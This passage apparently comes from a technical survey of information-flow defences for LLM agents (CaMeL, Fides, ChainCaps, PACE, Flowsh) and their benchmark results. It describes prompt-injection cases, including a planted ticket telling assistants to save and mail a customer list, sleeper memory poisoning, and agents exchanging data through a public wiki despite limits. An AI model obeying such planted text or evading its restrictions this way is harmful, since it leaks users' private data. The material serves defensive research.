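1. The rule compares pairs of runs, and a violation needs two runs that differ in what they disclose.
2. A single run has nothing to differ from except itself, so every run complies when taken alone.
3. A monitor without false alarms may not flag a compliant run.
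4. It therefore may not flag any run.

This result depends heavily on its definition of a false alarm. If an agent leaks the reasons and a monitor flags one of its messages, the theorem counts the flag as a false alarm because the message on its own is compliant, though most people would call the flag a correct detection.

Their second theorem avoids this problem. It covers agents that choose at random, as language models usually do. For these agents, the question is whether the *probability* of each offer depends on the hidden reason. Any single offer could have come from either a safe agent or a leaky one. A monitor that sees only the task, the free slots and the offer must treat both agents alike, so it is wrong about one of them, however intelligent it is.

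When an agent makes random choices, comparing runs gives evidence but not certainty. Suppose an agent offers slot 10 half the time when the hidden reason is a meeting and 60% of the time when it is an interview. To detect the difference at the usual 5% significance and 80% power, a tester would need about 390 runs with each reason. An auditor can do that before deployment, but doing it for every message would take far too much computation.

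Accepting false alarms may be less disruptive than it sounds. The company could require the assistant always to offer the earliest free slot. A monitor that sees the free slots can check this in a single run, and the choice of slot can then no longer depend on the reasons. The monitor would reject some harmless offers of a later slot, but the user would still get a meeting. This works when the authorised data determines one acceptable answer. It is much harder for a free-form email, where the wording could carry information too.

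### What the experiments found

Pandey and colleagues gave leaking pairs of runs to nine language models as judges, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote ten versions of the scheduling scenario and ran each three times, for 30 trials per judge. The judges first saw one action at a time and decided whether to block it, then saw both runs together.

| What the judge saw | Trials in which it objected |
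|---|---|
| A leaking pair, one step at a time | 0 of 30 for eight judges, 3 of 30 for Kimi K2.6 |
| A harmless pair, one step at a time | 0 of 30 for seven judges, 1 for Kimi K2.6, 2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| An injected instruction to forward data, one step at a time | 30 of 30 for all nine |
| Both runs of a leaking pair together | 30 of 30 for eight judges, 17 for Llama 4 Maverick |

The third row shows that the judges would block an obvious attack. They missed the leak because they lacked the information needed to detect it, and a more capable judge would have had the same difficulty. The last row is less conclusive. Pandey and colleagues report it only for pairs that did leak, so it doesn't show how often the judges would have flagged a harmless pair.

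A second experiment concerned a limit that a monitor *can* enforce in one run. An agent built on Qwen3-30B worked on a calendar task in which the user had consented to a limited total amount of disclosure. Each disclosure was acceptable alone, but together they could exceed the limit. The researchers ran the task 60 times under each of three conditions:

| Guard | Runs that exceeded the limit |
|---|---|
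| None | 22 of 60 |
| Checks each action against the stated purpose | 20 of 60 |
| Tracks the total disclosed so far | 0 of 60 |

The guard that tracked the total also blocked none of the harmless runs in two control groups of 60. Checking the purpose of each action made no measurable difference, much as in Zhu and Wang's tests of deployment workflows. An agent built on a different model, Gemma 4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard. So the per-action check is weak in general, but how often this leads to harm depends on the model.

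The third experiment looked for the calendar leak in Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers kept the free slots the same, changed only the hidden reason, and found no leak in 80 trials, which puts a 95% upper limit of 3.7% on the leak rate for this task. Their first analysis had reported a leak because their program counted a word that happened to differ between the two conditions, even though the slots offered were identical. Two messages from a language model nearly always differ in some way, so anyone who compares runs needs a policy that specifies which differences matter.

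The agent behaved well in this test because of the model, not any monitor, so the next model might not do the same. Pandey and colleagues also examined the published designs of six agent safeguards, including CaMeL and Fides, without running them, and found that none compares one run with another.

They also acknowledge that the tasks were synthetic, the tests of live agents covered few models, and nobody has yet measured how common such leaks are in realistic work with many tools. Someone must also choose *D* and α, which can take considerable judgment. The theorems hold for any choice, but a poor one would make an auditor look for the wrong leaks.

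### Computing the output from authorised data alone

A company can also prevent the leak without detecting it. If the part of the system that writes the message never sees the reasons, the message can't depend on them. For the calendar, this takes three steps:

1. A simple, trusted program reads the full calendar and extracts the free and busy times.
2. A model with a fresh context window receives only those times and the user's request.
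3. That model writes the proposal, and only its proposal goes out.

Pandey and colleagues compare this to *secure multi-execution*, a technique that Dominique Devriese and Frank Piessens published in 2010. It runs a program once for each level of secrecy. The public run gets default values in place of secrets, and only its output reaches the public. A program that never leaked anything still produces the same public output, so the technique can enforce noninterference without blocking harmless results.

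The drawbacks are an extra run and a less well-informed answer. For example, a scheduling assistant without access to the reasons might put a team meeting straight after a difficult interview.

The software company could use this method to send the email that its other rules blocked. One session could rank the tickets against the design note while a second, which has read neither, emails the release notes. A third could receive only one customer's contract and that customer's address. The employee or a fixed program has to start these sessions and write their instructions. If the assistant that has read the private files does this instead, its choices can carry private information into the new session.

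## How well do these methods work when a language model handles the data?

In an ordinary program, each instruction names its inputs, so a taint tracker knows which marks to carry over. A language model computes every word from its whole context window, and the output doesn't show which parts of the window mattered. The safe default is to give each output *y* the join of the labels of everything in the window, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ:

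*L*(*y*) = *L*(*x*₁) ⊕ … ⊕ *L*(*x*ₙ).

This loses the advantage of tracking data instead of sessions. Once the software company's assistant has read a ticket and a private design note, everything it writes counts as both private and untrusted, even an email that contains only the public release notes.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) reports how a policy check affects an agent's performance on AgentDojo, a benchmark that most of this research uses. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and a Slack messaging account. The version used in the paper has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals, which arrive as instructions planted in the data the agent reads. A program checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. An agent based on GPT-4o completed 84% of the user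 tasks, averaged over the four settings. With one label for the whole context and a policy check before each tool call, the attacks failed, but the agent completed only 42% of the user tasks.

Most newer designs try to stop the label from spreading by keeping untrusted data away from the model that makes the decisions.

### CaMeL plans before it reads

In 2023 Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models. A privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted data. A quarantined model reads untrusted data but can't call tools. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), adds a program and labels to this design:

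1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program that carries it out.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It keeps tool results in variables that the privileged model doesn't see, and records where each value came from.
3. If the program needs something from free text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments' labels against a policy. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) gives the typical rule that arguments such as a recipient or an amount must come from trusted fields.

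For the request that the session-wide rules got wrong, the program might be:

```
tickets = read_tickets("new")
note    = read_file("design note")
ranking = ask_quarantined("Rank by severity", tickets, note)
release = read_file("release notes")
send_mail("customer@example.com", release)
show_user(ranking)
```

A planted instruction in a ticket can distort the ranking, but no line of the program opens the customer list, and the quarantined model can't add a line that does. The policy allows the email because its contents come only from the release notes.

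*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) works out how much of the protection comes from the fixed plan alone. In 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack in AgentDojo's banking setting, the attack needs a tool call that the plan for the user's task would never contain. In the other 47, the plan already contains the calls the attack needs, so stopping it depends on the labels or on the model.

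A fixed plan can also give an attacker too much freedom. In one task, the agent had to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a loop that translated each instruction in the file into a tool call, so whoever wrote the file could choose the calls. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without its policy checks, two attacks succeeded this way. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only half as many tasks.

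*SPA* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for another agent that plans first. Without label checks, four attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, all in the banking setting. With the checks, none of 949 attacks succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell from 53% to 29%. The checks typically stopped a plan because it passed an untrusted tool result to a tool that required trusted input, which is common in ordinary work.

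CaMeL's label tracking also has gaps. Garby and colleagues found that it raises a variable's label only when the program executes an assignment, so Fenton's trick with a skipped assignment still leaks a secret. The tracking also doesn't cover the ordinary Python loop around CaMeL's interpreter, which retries after a failure. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret one bit at a time. Both leaks need an unusual program, and the privileged model writes the program before it reads anything hostile, so they are probably less a practical danger than a sign that CaMeL has no proof of noninterference.

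Garby and colleagues do have such a proof for their own agent, Randori. They wrote Randori in a small programming language that tracks labels through every operation, and they checked the proofs by computer. The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that the model writes during a run, but it does not rule out leaks that occur when someone can observe whether a program finishes. With its checks always on, Randori completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

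Randori avoids CaMeL's loss of utility by letting the plan mark an untrusted value as trusted, which is called *endorsement*. Both successful attacks relied on endorsement. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Without endorsement, Randori blocks this attack but would also block the legitimate payment.

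### How CaMeL does in other tests

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, ran CaMeL with newer models. For each benchmark and model, they report the group of attacks that succeeded most often:

| Benchmark and model | Attacks succeeding: no defence | Attacks succeeding: CaMeL | Tasks completed: no defence | Tasks completed: CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Qwen-3.8-27B | 48% | 0.3% | 63% | 35% |
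| AgentDojo, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% | 28% | 76% | 60% |
| AgentDojo, gpt-5.6-luna | 100% | 36% | 74% | 57% |
| AgentDyn, gpt-5.6-luna | 20% | 0% | 75% | 0% |

The 28% and 36% are hard to reconcile with the zero that Garby and colleagues found with policy checks on. They tested only the banking setting, and someone has to write CaMeL's policies for each set of tools, so different policies may explain much of the gap.

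*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) also reports the zero in the last column, citing AgentDyn's creators. CaMeL is probably a poor fit for this benchmark because its plan can't change in response to what the tools return. Even when the steps are predictable, the program must process a tool's output before any model has seen an example of it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, therefore had to add a full description of the output format to every tool. This is a modest job that a company needs to do only once per tool.

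### Fides lets the planner look, at a price

Fides, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, is more flexible because its planner can change its plan as it goes. Each piece of data has a label that records whether it is trusted and who may read it. When a tool returns something that would worsen the context's label, Fides stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner then has three options:

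- It can pass the variable to another tool without seeing the contents.
- It can have a quarantined model answer a question about the contents, and store the answer in a new variable.
- It can read the contents, after which the context takes on their label.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual rule for tools that send data out, under which Fides allows a call if the planner decided on it in a trusted context or if every recipient may read the data. This closely resembles the software company's combined rule, which refuses outside mail only when the assistant is both private and untrusted. But Fides applies its rule to one message and its recipients, and untrusted text affects the context only if the planner reads it.

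The quarantined model can also give the planner an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. If the assistant needs to know whether a ticket reports a crash, an instruction planted in the ticket can make the answer wrong, but a one-bit answer can't carry another instruction to the planner. A policy can therefore let the agent act on such answers. An attacker who can influence many of them could still steer the agent a little at a time. Costa and colleagues didn't use this feature in their tests.

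Fides guarantees *explicit secrecy*, which rules out explicit flows of private data to anyone not allowed to read it but does not rule out implicit flows. Costa and colleagues consider full noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any public action after the agent reads private data.

With its policies on, Fides stopped every attack in AgentDojo that the policies covered. These are the shares of tasks that the GPT-4o agents completed when nobody was attacking them:

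| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| One label for the context | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| Fides | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Fides recovers some of the lost work, except in the travel setting. Many travel tools were already allowed to run in an untrusted context, so hiding data brought little benefit, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger model, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks. Both models are now long out of date, and a current model would probably lose less work.

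Better models can't prevent all of the loss in usefulness, because in some tasks the next step depends on what untrusted data says. Costa and colleagues classified 5% of the workspace tasks and 10% of the travel tasks this way, but more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to Fides. The comparisons count a task as failed when Fides would need a person's approval, but let the undefended agent act without any. Real products often ask the user before every important action. Under that requirement, an undefended agent using o3-mini completed 24% of AgentDojo's tasks without help, against 50% for Fides and 59% for Prudentia, their extension of it. Prudentia's planner has access to the policies and can take them into account.

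Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user answers one question instead of ten. That one answer matters more, though, because a planted eleventh item would also be trusted.

*APPA* (2026) gives the agent a way to recover when a label blocks a call, instead of ending the task. With this method, agents completed between 64% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. The benchmarks differ from those used for Fides, so the results can't be compared directly.

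Fides also did much worse when a different group tested it. Prudentia stopped every attack in WASP, a benchmark in which agents use copies of GitLab and Reddit, and Kolluri and colleagues report similar results for Fides. When Li, Wang and colleagues ran Fides on WASP, 24% to 40% of attacks succeeded, more than against the undefended agent. The two tests probably used different labels or policies, because a policy that blocks every click and keystroke in an untrusted context, as Prudentia's did, shouldn't allow this.

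### ChainCaps limits where each value may go

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each value a *budget*, the set of sinks that the value may still reach. It runs as a program between the agent and its MCP servers, so neither the model nor the servers need to change. Each tool has a *manifest* that describes the data it supplies, the sinks it can reach and the limits on what it passes on.

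When a tool *t* combines values *x*₁ to *x*ₖ into a result *y*, the result's budget is the intersection

*B*(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*x*ₖ),

where Pass(*t*) is the limit in the tool's manifest. In Jiang and colleagues' example, an employee asks an agent to compare the company's salaries with the rest of the industry and mail a summary to a distribution list. Suppose salaries may appear on the employee's screen but go nowhere else:

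| Step | Result | Sinks it may reach |
|---|---|---|
| Read the salary spreadsheet | Salaries | screen |
| Fetch industry figures from the web | Industry figures | screen, mail, web |
| Summarise both | Summary | screen |
| Mail the summary | **refused** | |
| Show the summary to the employee | allowed | |

The agent had permission for every step, every tool worked as intended, and nobody had planted an instruction. Without ChainCaps, the agent would still have mailed out the salary data.

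Jiang and colleagues prove a *non-amplification theorem*. Let *s* be the sink that a call needs, and let Init(*o*) be the original budget of a source *o*. If ChainCaps allows the call without declassification, then

*s* ∈ Init(*o*) for every source *o* that contributed to the call's arguments.

The theorem holds because each step replaces budgets with their intersection, which contains a sink only if all of those budgets do. If the final budget contains *s*, every original budget must have contained it too. The agent therefore can't use a chain of tools, however long, to send a value to a sink that the value's source ruled out. The theorem assumes accurate manifests and covers only data that passes visibly through the proxy.

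The paper also argues that budgets are better than labels. With *m* sinks, there are 2ᵐ sets of permitted sinks. A system that gives each value one label from a list needs a separate label for each set, or about a million labels for 20 sinks. A budget needs only one bit per sink, or 20 bits in total.

This argument is about notation, since twenty bits can also take about a million values and a label can be a set. Denning used sets of marks as labels in 1976. Fides labels data with the set of people who may read it and intersects those sets when it combines data. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that rich label systems can express many such policies, and they limit their claim to systems with one simple label per value.

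The theorem also shows that ChainCaps allows a call when each source, taken alone, may reach the sink. Like Denning's lattice, its budgets therefore can't allow contracts and tickets to be emailed separately while refusing an email based on both.

They are a good substitute, though, because a budget can limit a sink to certain destinations. The company could allow each contract to be mailed only to its own customer, and give the customer list no mail permission. The attack in the planted ticket would then fail, and the assistant could still mail a customer their contract after reading a stranger's ticket.

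The shared context window is a problem for ChainCaps too. ChainCaps keeps one budget for the whole context. Each time the model reads a value, it intersects this budget with the value's own, and every later call must stay within the result. After the assistant opens the internal design note, it can't mail the public release notes. If it opens two customers' contracts, it can't mail either one. Jiang and colleagues found false alarms in 45% of a set of difficult but harmless scenarios. Starting a new context budget for each task cut this to 20%.

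### ChainCaps in tests

The main test had 56 attacks and 26 harmless tasks, which each of five models ran three times:

| Model | Attacks succeeding without ChainCaps | Attacks succeeding with ChainCaps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0% |

The agents still completed 96–100% of the harmless tasks, and the median delay was only 0.13 milliseconds per call. Many of the attacks that got through used the command line. In some, for example, the agent wrote a script and ran it later. The proxy can detect that the agent ran a command but not where the command sent the data.

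These results come from expert manifests, and the protection depends heavily on them:

| Manifests | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 100% | 100% |
| Written with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Naive | 27.3% | 50% |

The percentages could come from as few as 11 attacks, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop is too large to ignore. Naive manifests were worse in both respects, letting most attacks through and blocking half of the legitimate work. A checklist seems to fix most of these problems, which is encouraging for a company without security experts.

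Jiang and colleagues also report that ChainCaps blocked 58.9% of recorded attack runs from Claude Sonnet 4, against 16.7% for Fides. They modelled Fides as a system with simple labels and applied that model to the recordings, rather than running Fides itself. The model leaves out the sets of readers and hidden variables that make Fides useful. The comparison therefore shows that simple labels do worse than budgets on these attacks, but it is weak evidence about how Fides would perform.

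### Guessing what influenced the output

The designs so far treat every input to the model as if it influences every output. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, a system designed to identify which inputs actually had an influence. It searches the log of a finished run for three kinds of influence: content that reappears in an action, content that changed which action the agent took, and content that came back later from the agent's memory.

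1. NeuroTaint builds a graph of the run that links each source to the later steps it could have reached, including steps in later sessions.
2. For each sensitive action, it looks for traces of the source in the action's arguments. It checks for a marker that it added to the source, then for copied text, and finally for text with a similar meaning.
3. If it finds none, it asks a language model whether the agent would have taken the same action if the source had contained nothing of interest.

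The last step tries to compare two runs when only one took place. It can detect that a ticket made the assistant choose a different tool, even if the ticket left no text behind. But the answer is a model's guess about the missing run, and the confidence score is also the model's estimate.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios of their own, half of which contained a real flow from source to sink. It found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. In most of the flows it missed, the agent had paraphrased the text several times, and most false alarms came from harmless text on the same topic as the source. A baseline built on Fides found 108 flows and raised 106 false alarms, because it treated any path from a source to a sink as a flow. The two did about equally well on InjecAgent.

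NeuroTaint runs after the agent has finished, so it can help a company investigate a theft but can't prevent one. It also misses some flows, which makes it risky to use for relaxing labels. If the company removed the private label whenever NeuroTaint detected no influence, an attacker could get the label removed just by having the text paraphrased a few more times.

FlowSeal, described in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026), uses a model to relax labels. Once the agent has read private records, FlowSeal gives the whole context a restrictive label. When the agent tries to write to an outsider, a separate model receives only the private records and the proposed output, and answers "safe" or "blocked". For the software company, this checker could compare the release notes with the design note and allow the email.

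Shim and colleagues designed FlowSeal to stop outsiders who trick an agent into revealing private information without planting instructions. In one attack, an outsider fills a shared page with true and false claims about someone's health and asks the agent to delete the errors. The agent writes nothing private, but the claims it leaves reveal the truth. In their tests, agents using FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of private items and completed 72% of harmless tasks, against 76% for the best alternative. FlowSeal relies on a checker to judge whether proposed output is safe, and its security theorem holds except when the checker is wrong. The tests exclude prompt injection, so they don't show how the checker would handle output containing instructions to answer "safe".

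PACE runs two checks just before each tool call takes effect. One traces where the call's arguments came from and looks for a path from untrusted or protected data to an unsafe action. The other turns the user's request into a list of permitted effects, such as a specific payment to a specific account, and blocks anything else.

Across eight benchmarks and three models, PACE had the lowest attack success rate of all the defences in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. On AgentDojo, it let through 0% to 8% of attacks in the worst group and completed nearly as many tasks as an undefended agent. It did much worse on one version of InjecAgent, where 31% of attacks succeeded against gpt-5.6-luna.

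Li, Wang and colleagues also switched parts of PACE off, using a smaller set of AgentDojo cases and Qwen-3.8-27B:

| Checks switched on | Attacks succeeding | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 77% |
| Tracing only | 0% | 14% |
| Comparison with the request only | 0% | 65% |
| Full system | 0% | 67% |

Tracing data alone blocks nearly every action, because most useful actions depend on something untrusted. Comparing the action with the request gives the same protection while blocking far fewer useful actions. So most of PACE's success comes from a permission list written for one task, much like the policies in Tiffany and colleagues' Sapien, and little comes from finer data tracking.

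The tested version of PACE also has a weaker guarantee than the paper's theorems describe, because it can restore a call that the tracing part blocked. Its search for copied secrets recognises common encodings but misses paraphrases, translations and text split into pieces, which a language model can easily produce.

### Relying on the model to resist

A company could also use none of these methods and trust the model to ignore planted instructions. This blocks no useful work, and newer models are better at ignoring them. Shim and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often against prompt injection as a production model from four months earlier. In the Trajectory Labs evaluation, three Claude models with screening software also resisted every attempt.

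Other tests from 2026 are much less reassuring. In Jiang and colleagues' test, even the best model without a defence failed against a quarter of the attacks, though some of those attacks were ordinary requests that broke a company policy the model may not have known. Li, Wang and colleagues tested three newer models and again report the worst group of attacks:

| Undefended model | AgentDojo | WASP |
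|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 100% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% | 10% |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48% | 19% |

The same model can look nearly safe on one benchmark and defenceless on another, so a single success rate is a poor guide to how it will do against a new attack. In *The Devil is in the Context* (November 2026), a recent model resisted every attack taken from existing benchmarks, but 17.5% of the researchers' new attacks succeeded. CaMeL reduced this to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of the tasks. Another defence let through 7.5% of the attacks and completed 90% of the tasks, which many companies would prefer. The percentages would fit a test with only 40 cases, so the difference between 2.5% and 7.5% could be two attacks.

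These models are no longer the newest. The strongest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI as of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, probably resist more of these attacks. But even a low failure rate may be too high when an attacker can try repeatedly for free, and anyone can file a ticket with the software company. If one planted ticket in 250 succeeded, and each attempt were independent, an attacker who filed 200 would have a 55% chance of at least one theft. Repeated attempts don't help the attacker when a rule removes the route for the data.

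Even with labels, the company needs a model that resists manipulation. Garby and colleagues point out that several systems, including CaMeL, Fides and Randori, fail on much the same few cases, in which the attack changes only the meaning of text that the agent is supposed to use. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, and someone has replaced the bill, the file is labeled untrusted, just as it would be with the real bill, so the model or the user has to notice that the bill is wrong.

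## How far does one context extend?

Most of the rules described so far apply within a single session. Meta counts an agent's properties over a session, and the seven-state monitor starts with an empty record whenever an employee opens a new session. But a context can outlast the session if anything the assistant read is saved, and developers increasingly build assistants that keep notes and memories.

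### A note for tomorrow

Suppose the software company lets its assistant save notes in the folder that holds the company's private documents. A stranger files a new ticket with instructions for AI assistants to save a note titled "Pending mail" containing the customer list and an address to send it to.

| | Monday's session | Tuesday's session |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's request | Rank the new tickets | Send any pending mail |
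| The assistant reads | The tickets and the customer list | The note |
| Scopes used to read and send | `tickets.read`, `files.read` | `files.read`, `mail.send` |
| Monitor's decision | allow | allow |

On Tuesday the assistant sends the customer list to the stranger, although neither session used all three scopes. The four-state rule against theft fails too, because Tuesday's session hasn't opened a ticket. The note doesn't have to contain private data. If it contains only an instruction to copy a certain address on every contract the assistant mails, the assistant will send Tuesday's contracts to that address.

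The company could reclassify `files.read`. Outsiders can now get text into the folder through the assistant, so the scope brings in untrusted content as well as private data, and adding `mail.send` completes the trifecta. The new classification would be correct, but it would stop the assistant from ever mailing a customer their contract.

A more precise rule would link the sessions. If session *j* reads something that session *i* wrote, *j* should inherit the roles that *i* had already covered:

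roles(*j*) = ρ(scopes used in *j*) ∪ roles(*i*) for every such *i*.

Tuesday's session would then start to count as exposed to untrusted content when it opened the note, and the monitor would refuse the mail. To apply this rule, the company needs a record of where everything the assistant reads came from. That is harder for some carriers than for a note:

- **A shared file.** One employee's assistant may write the file and another's may read it, so a record kept for each employee misses the link.
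- **Agent memory.** In the notation of *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks through memory, session *t* starts with the text *c*ₜ = retrieve(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ), where *M*ₜ₋₁ is the memory after the previous session and *x*ₜ is the user's request. This retrieval happens before the session's first action, so a monitor that counts only tool calls has nothing to count.
- **A calendar entry.** Monday's session can write an instruction into the description of a meeting, and a later session reads it when planning the week. The text spends the night on the calendar provider's servers, which don't store the company's labels.

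### Poisoned memory

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested an attack of this kind, which it calls sleeper memory poisoning. A document or web page leads an assistant to store a false memory about its user, and the assistant acts on that memory after the page is gone. The same planted text could work on many models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Warnings in the assistant's instructions helped with some models and attacks but not others.

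*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that agents do better on long tasks when they save and retrieve a lot, but that this also gives attackers more openings. Limiting memory use would reduce the risk, but also make memory less useful. The paper also finds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory. But some published attacks are less practical than they sound. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that one of them required the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, which a system that removes duplicates would prevent.

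A replaced bill like the one described earlier can also remain in memory. In an example from *SPA*, an attacker changes the bank account on an invoice, an agent retrieves that invoice on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday".

*SPA*'s agent stores each result with its label and shows later plans only a description of the result. To test this, the researchers split AgentDojo's 97 tasks into conversations of two to five requests:

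| Saved results | Label checks | Tasks completed | Attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner reads the values | no | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| Planner reads descriptions only | no | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Planner reads descriptions only | yes | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The label checks stopped the agent from completing nearly half of the tasks it could otherwise complete, while almost no attacks succeeded even without the checks. But *SPA* acknowledges that its attacks mostly target the current request and only weakly test delayed poisoning. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how much the checks limit the agent, but a poor test of how well they prevent attacks.

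### One agent reads and another sends

A company can also divide the work between agents. Suppose one agent has `files.read` and `tickets.read`, and another has only `mail.send`. Each satisfies the combination rule. But if the first can pass the second a message to send, together they can do everything their combined scopes allow, and the attack using the planted ticket works again.

Forbidding the agents to message each other may not be enough. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which agents that OpenAI had limited to reading web pages still exchanged messages with other agents through a public wiki. This was possible because even a request to read a page can carry data.

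Android had the same problem with apps, because rules like Kirin's check one app at a time. Schlegel, Zhang and colleagues (2011), in *Soundcomber*, built a pair of apps to get around such a rule:

1. The first app poses as a voice recorder. It has access to the microphone but not the internet.
2. When the user phones a credit-card company, the app records the call, recognises the company's phone menu and extracts the card number that the user speaks or types.
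3. It passes the number to a second app, which has internet access but no access to the microphone.
4. The second app sends the number to the attacker.

If the phone restricts messages between apps, the first app can signal the second by switching the vibration setting on and off. Android announces each change to any app listening for it, without requiring a permission. This method carried 87 bits per second, so sending a 16-digit card number took less than a second. The first app could also send the number without the second app, by having the phone's browser open an address that contained it.

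Schlegel and colleagues' defence switches off recording during calls to numbers on a list, such as those of credit-card companies, rather than trying to close all these channels. It protects the data at the source, but only if someone thought to list the number.

In *Analysis of the Communication between Colluding Applications on Modern Smartphones* (2012), Marforio, Ritzdorf and colleagues measured many more channels on two phones. The hidden ones carried between about 0.5 and 4,300 bits per second. A channel that worked by making the processor busy or idle carried only 3.7 bits per second, but that was enough to transfer a 135-byte set of contacts in about five minutes.

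They also tested two defences. TaintDroid detected private data that one app left for another in the phone's internal storage, but not on the memory card, because the card's file system couldn't store its labels. XManDroid, which restricts communication between apps, blocked most of the channels but missed three, including the one that used a busy processor. It also blocked harmless exchanges, because it didn't check what data the apps were sending.

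These were demonstrations, so they don't show how often real apps pool their permissions. In *Collusive Data Leak and More*, Bosu, Liu and colleagues (2017) looked for pairs that do this among 100,206 popular apps from Google's store. That many apps form about five billion pairs, so their program analysed each app once and used a database to match apps that send private data with apps that could receive it.

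It found 16,712 pairs in which the receiving app lacked permission for the data and then leaked it. Only 33 apps sent the data. Most of the pairs leaked it to a log or a settings file, and only 325 could send it over the internet or by text message. When the researchers checked ten of the program's findings by hand, they found that five of the receiving apps were not designed to process the data. They also couldn't tell whether any of the leaks were deliberate. The study is better evidence that apps can leak data through one another by accident than that many of them are designed to leak it together.

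AppCensus' *Baidu and Salmonads Saving IMEI on the Filesystem* documents a clearer case, in which many apps contained the same component from the Chinese company Baidu. If one app had permission to read the phone's identifying number, the component saved the number in a shared file, where its copies in other apps could read it. The researchers put a made-up value in the file and installed a Disney app, which sent that value to Baidu. Two agents that use the same outside tool could share data this way, even if they can't message each other.

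### Labels that outlast the session

The usual remedy is to store a label with everything an agent writes, and to give that label to whatever reads it later. Kim and colleagues built this into a *shell*, the program through which an agent runs commands on a computer. Flowsh records which files each command opens and which sites it contacts. If *L* is the label of the agent's context, *f*₁ to *f*ₘ are the labels of the files and *e*₁ to *e*ₙ are those of the sites, everything that the command writes gets the label

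*L* ⊕ *f*₁ ⊕ … ⊕ *f*ₘ ⊕ *e*₁ ⊕ … ⊕ *e*ₙ.

If the command changes an existing file, Flowsh also joins the file's old label to the new one. It stores the combined label in the file's metadata, where the agent can't edit it. The label survives a new session or a restart. Monday's note would be both private and untrusted, so Tuesday's session would get both marks when it opened the note, and the mail would be refused.

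*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) treats a sub-agent's answer much as Fides treats a hidden variable. The main agent can pass the answer on without reading it, or read it and take on its label.

Flowsh's policy on sending data out is nearly the same as the software company's combined rule. It refuses a request only if the context is untrusted and the recipient isn't allowed to read the data. Kim and colleagues tested it on 17 office tasks, some spread over two sessions, and ran each three times:

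| Data the task needs | Completed without approvals | Completed with approvals | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted only, or public only | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 0 |
| Untrusted and private | 6 of 27 | 21 of 27 | 2.5 |

None of 40 attacks succeeded without approvals, even though the researchers let the attacker dictate the model's output once it had read the planted text. The rule didn't hinder tasks that kept untrusted and private data separate, but the agent usually needed a person's help with tasks that mixed them. The test simulated this person with an approver that refused every attack and approved everything else. Real employees sometimes approve attacks and refuse legitimate requests, so the protection with approvals would be weaker in practice.

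Stored labels also work only where the storage supports them. TaintDroid lost its labels on the memory card because it kept them in the same kind of file metadata that Flowsh uses. Flowsh gives unlabeled files a default label, which therefore has to be strict. A calendar entry needs a new label when it comes back from the provider. If the company trusted every entry created by an employee's account, the instruction the assistant wrote on Monday would come back as trusted.

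### Why labels end up everywhere

Like floating labels, stored labels only become more restrictive unless someone deliberately relaxes them. *APPA* proves this for a label made of a set of permitted readers and a level of trust. Suppose an agent starts with readers *R*₀ and trust *t*₀, and its *i*th action brings in data with readers *A*ᵢ and trust *r*ᵢ. After *n* actions its label is

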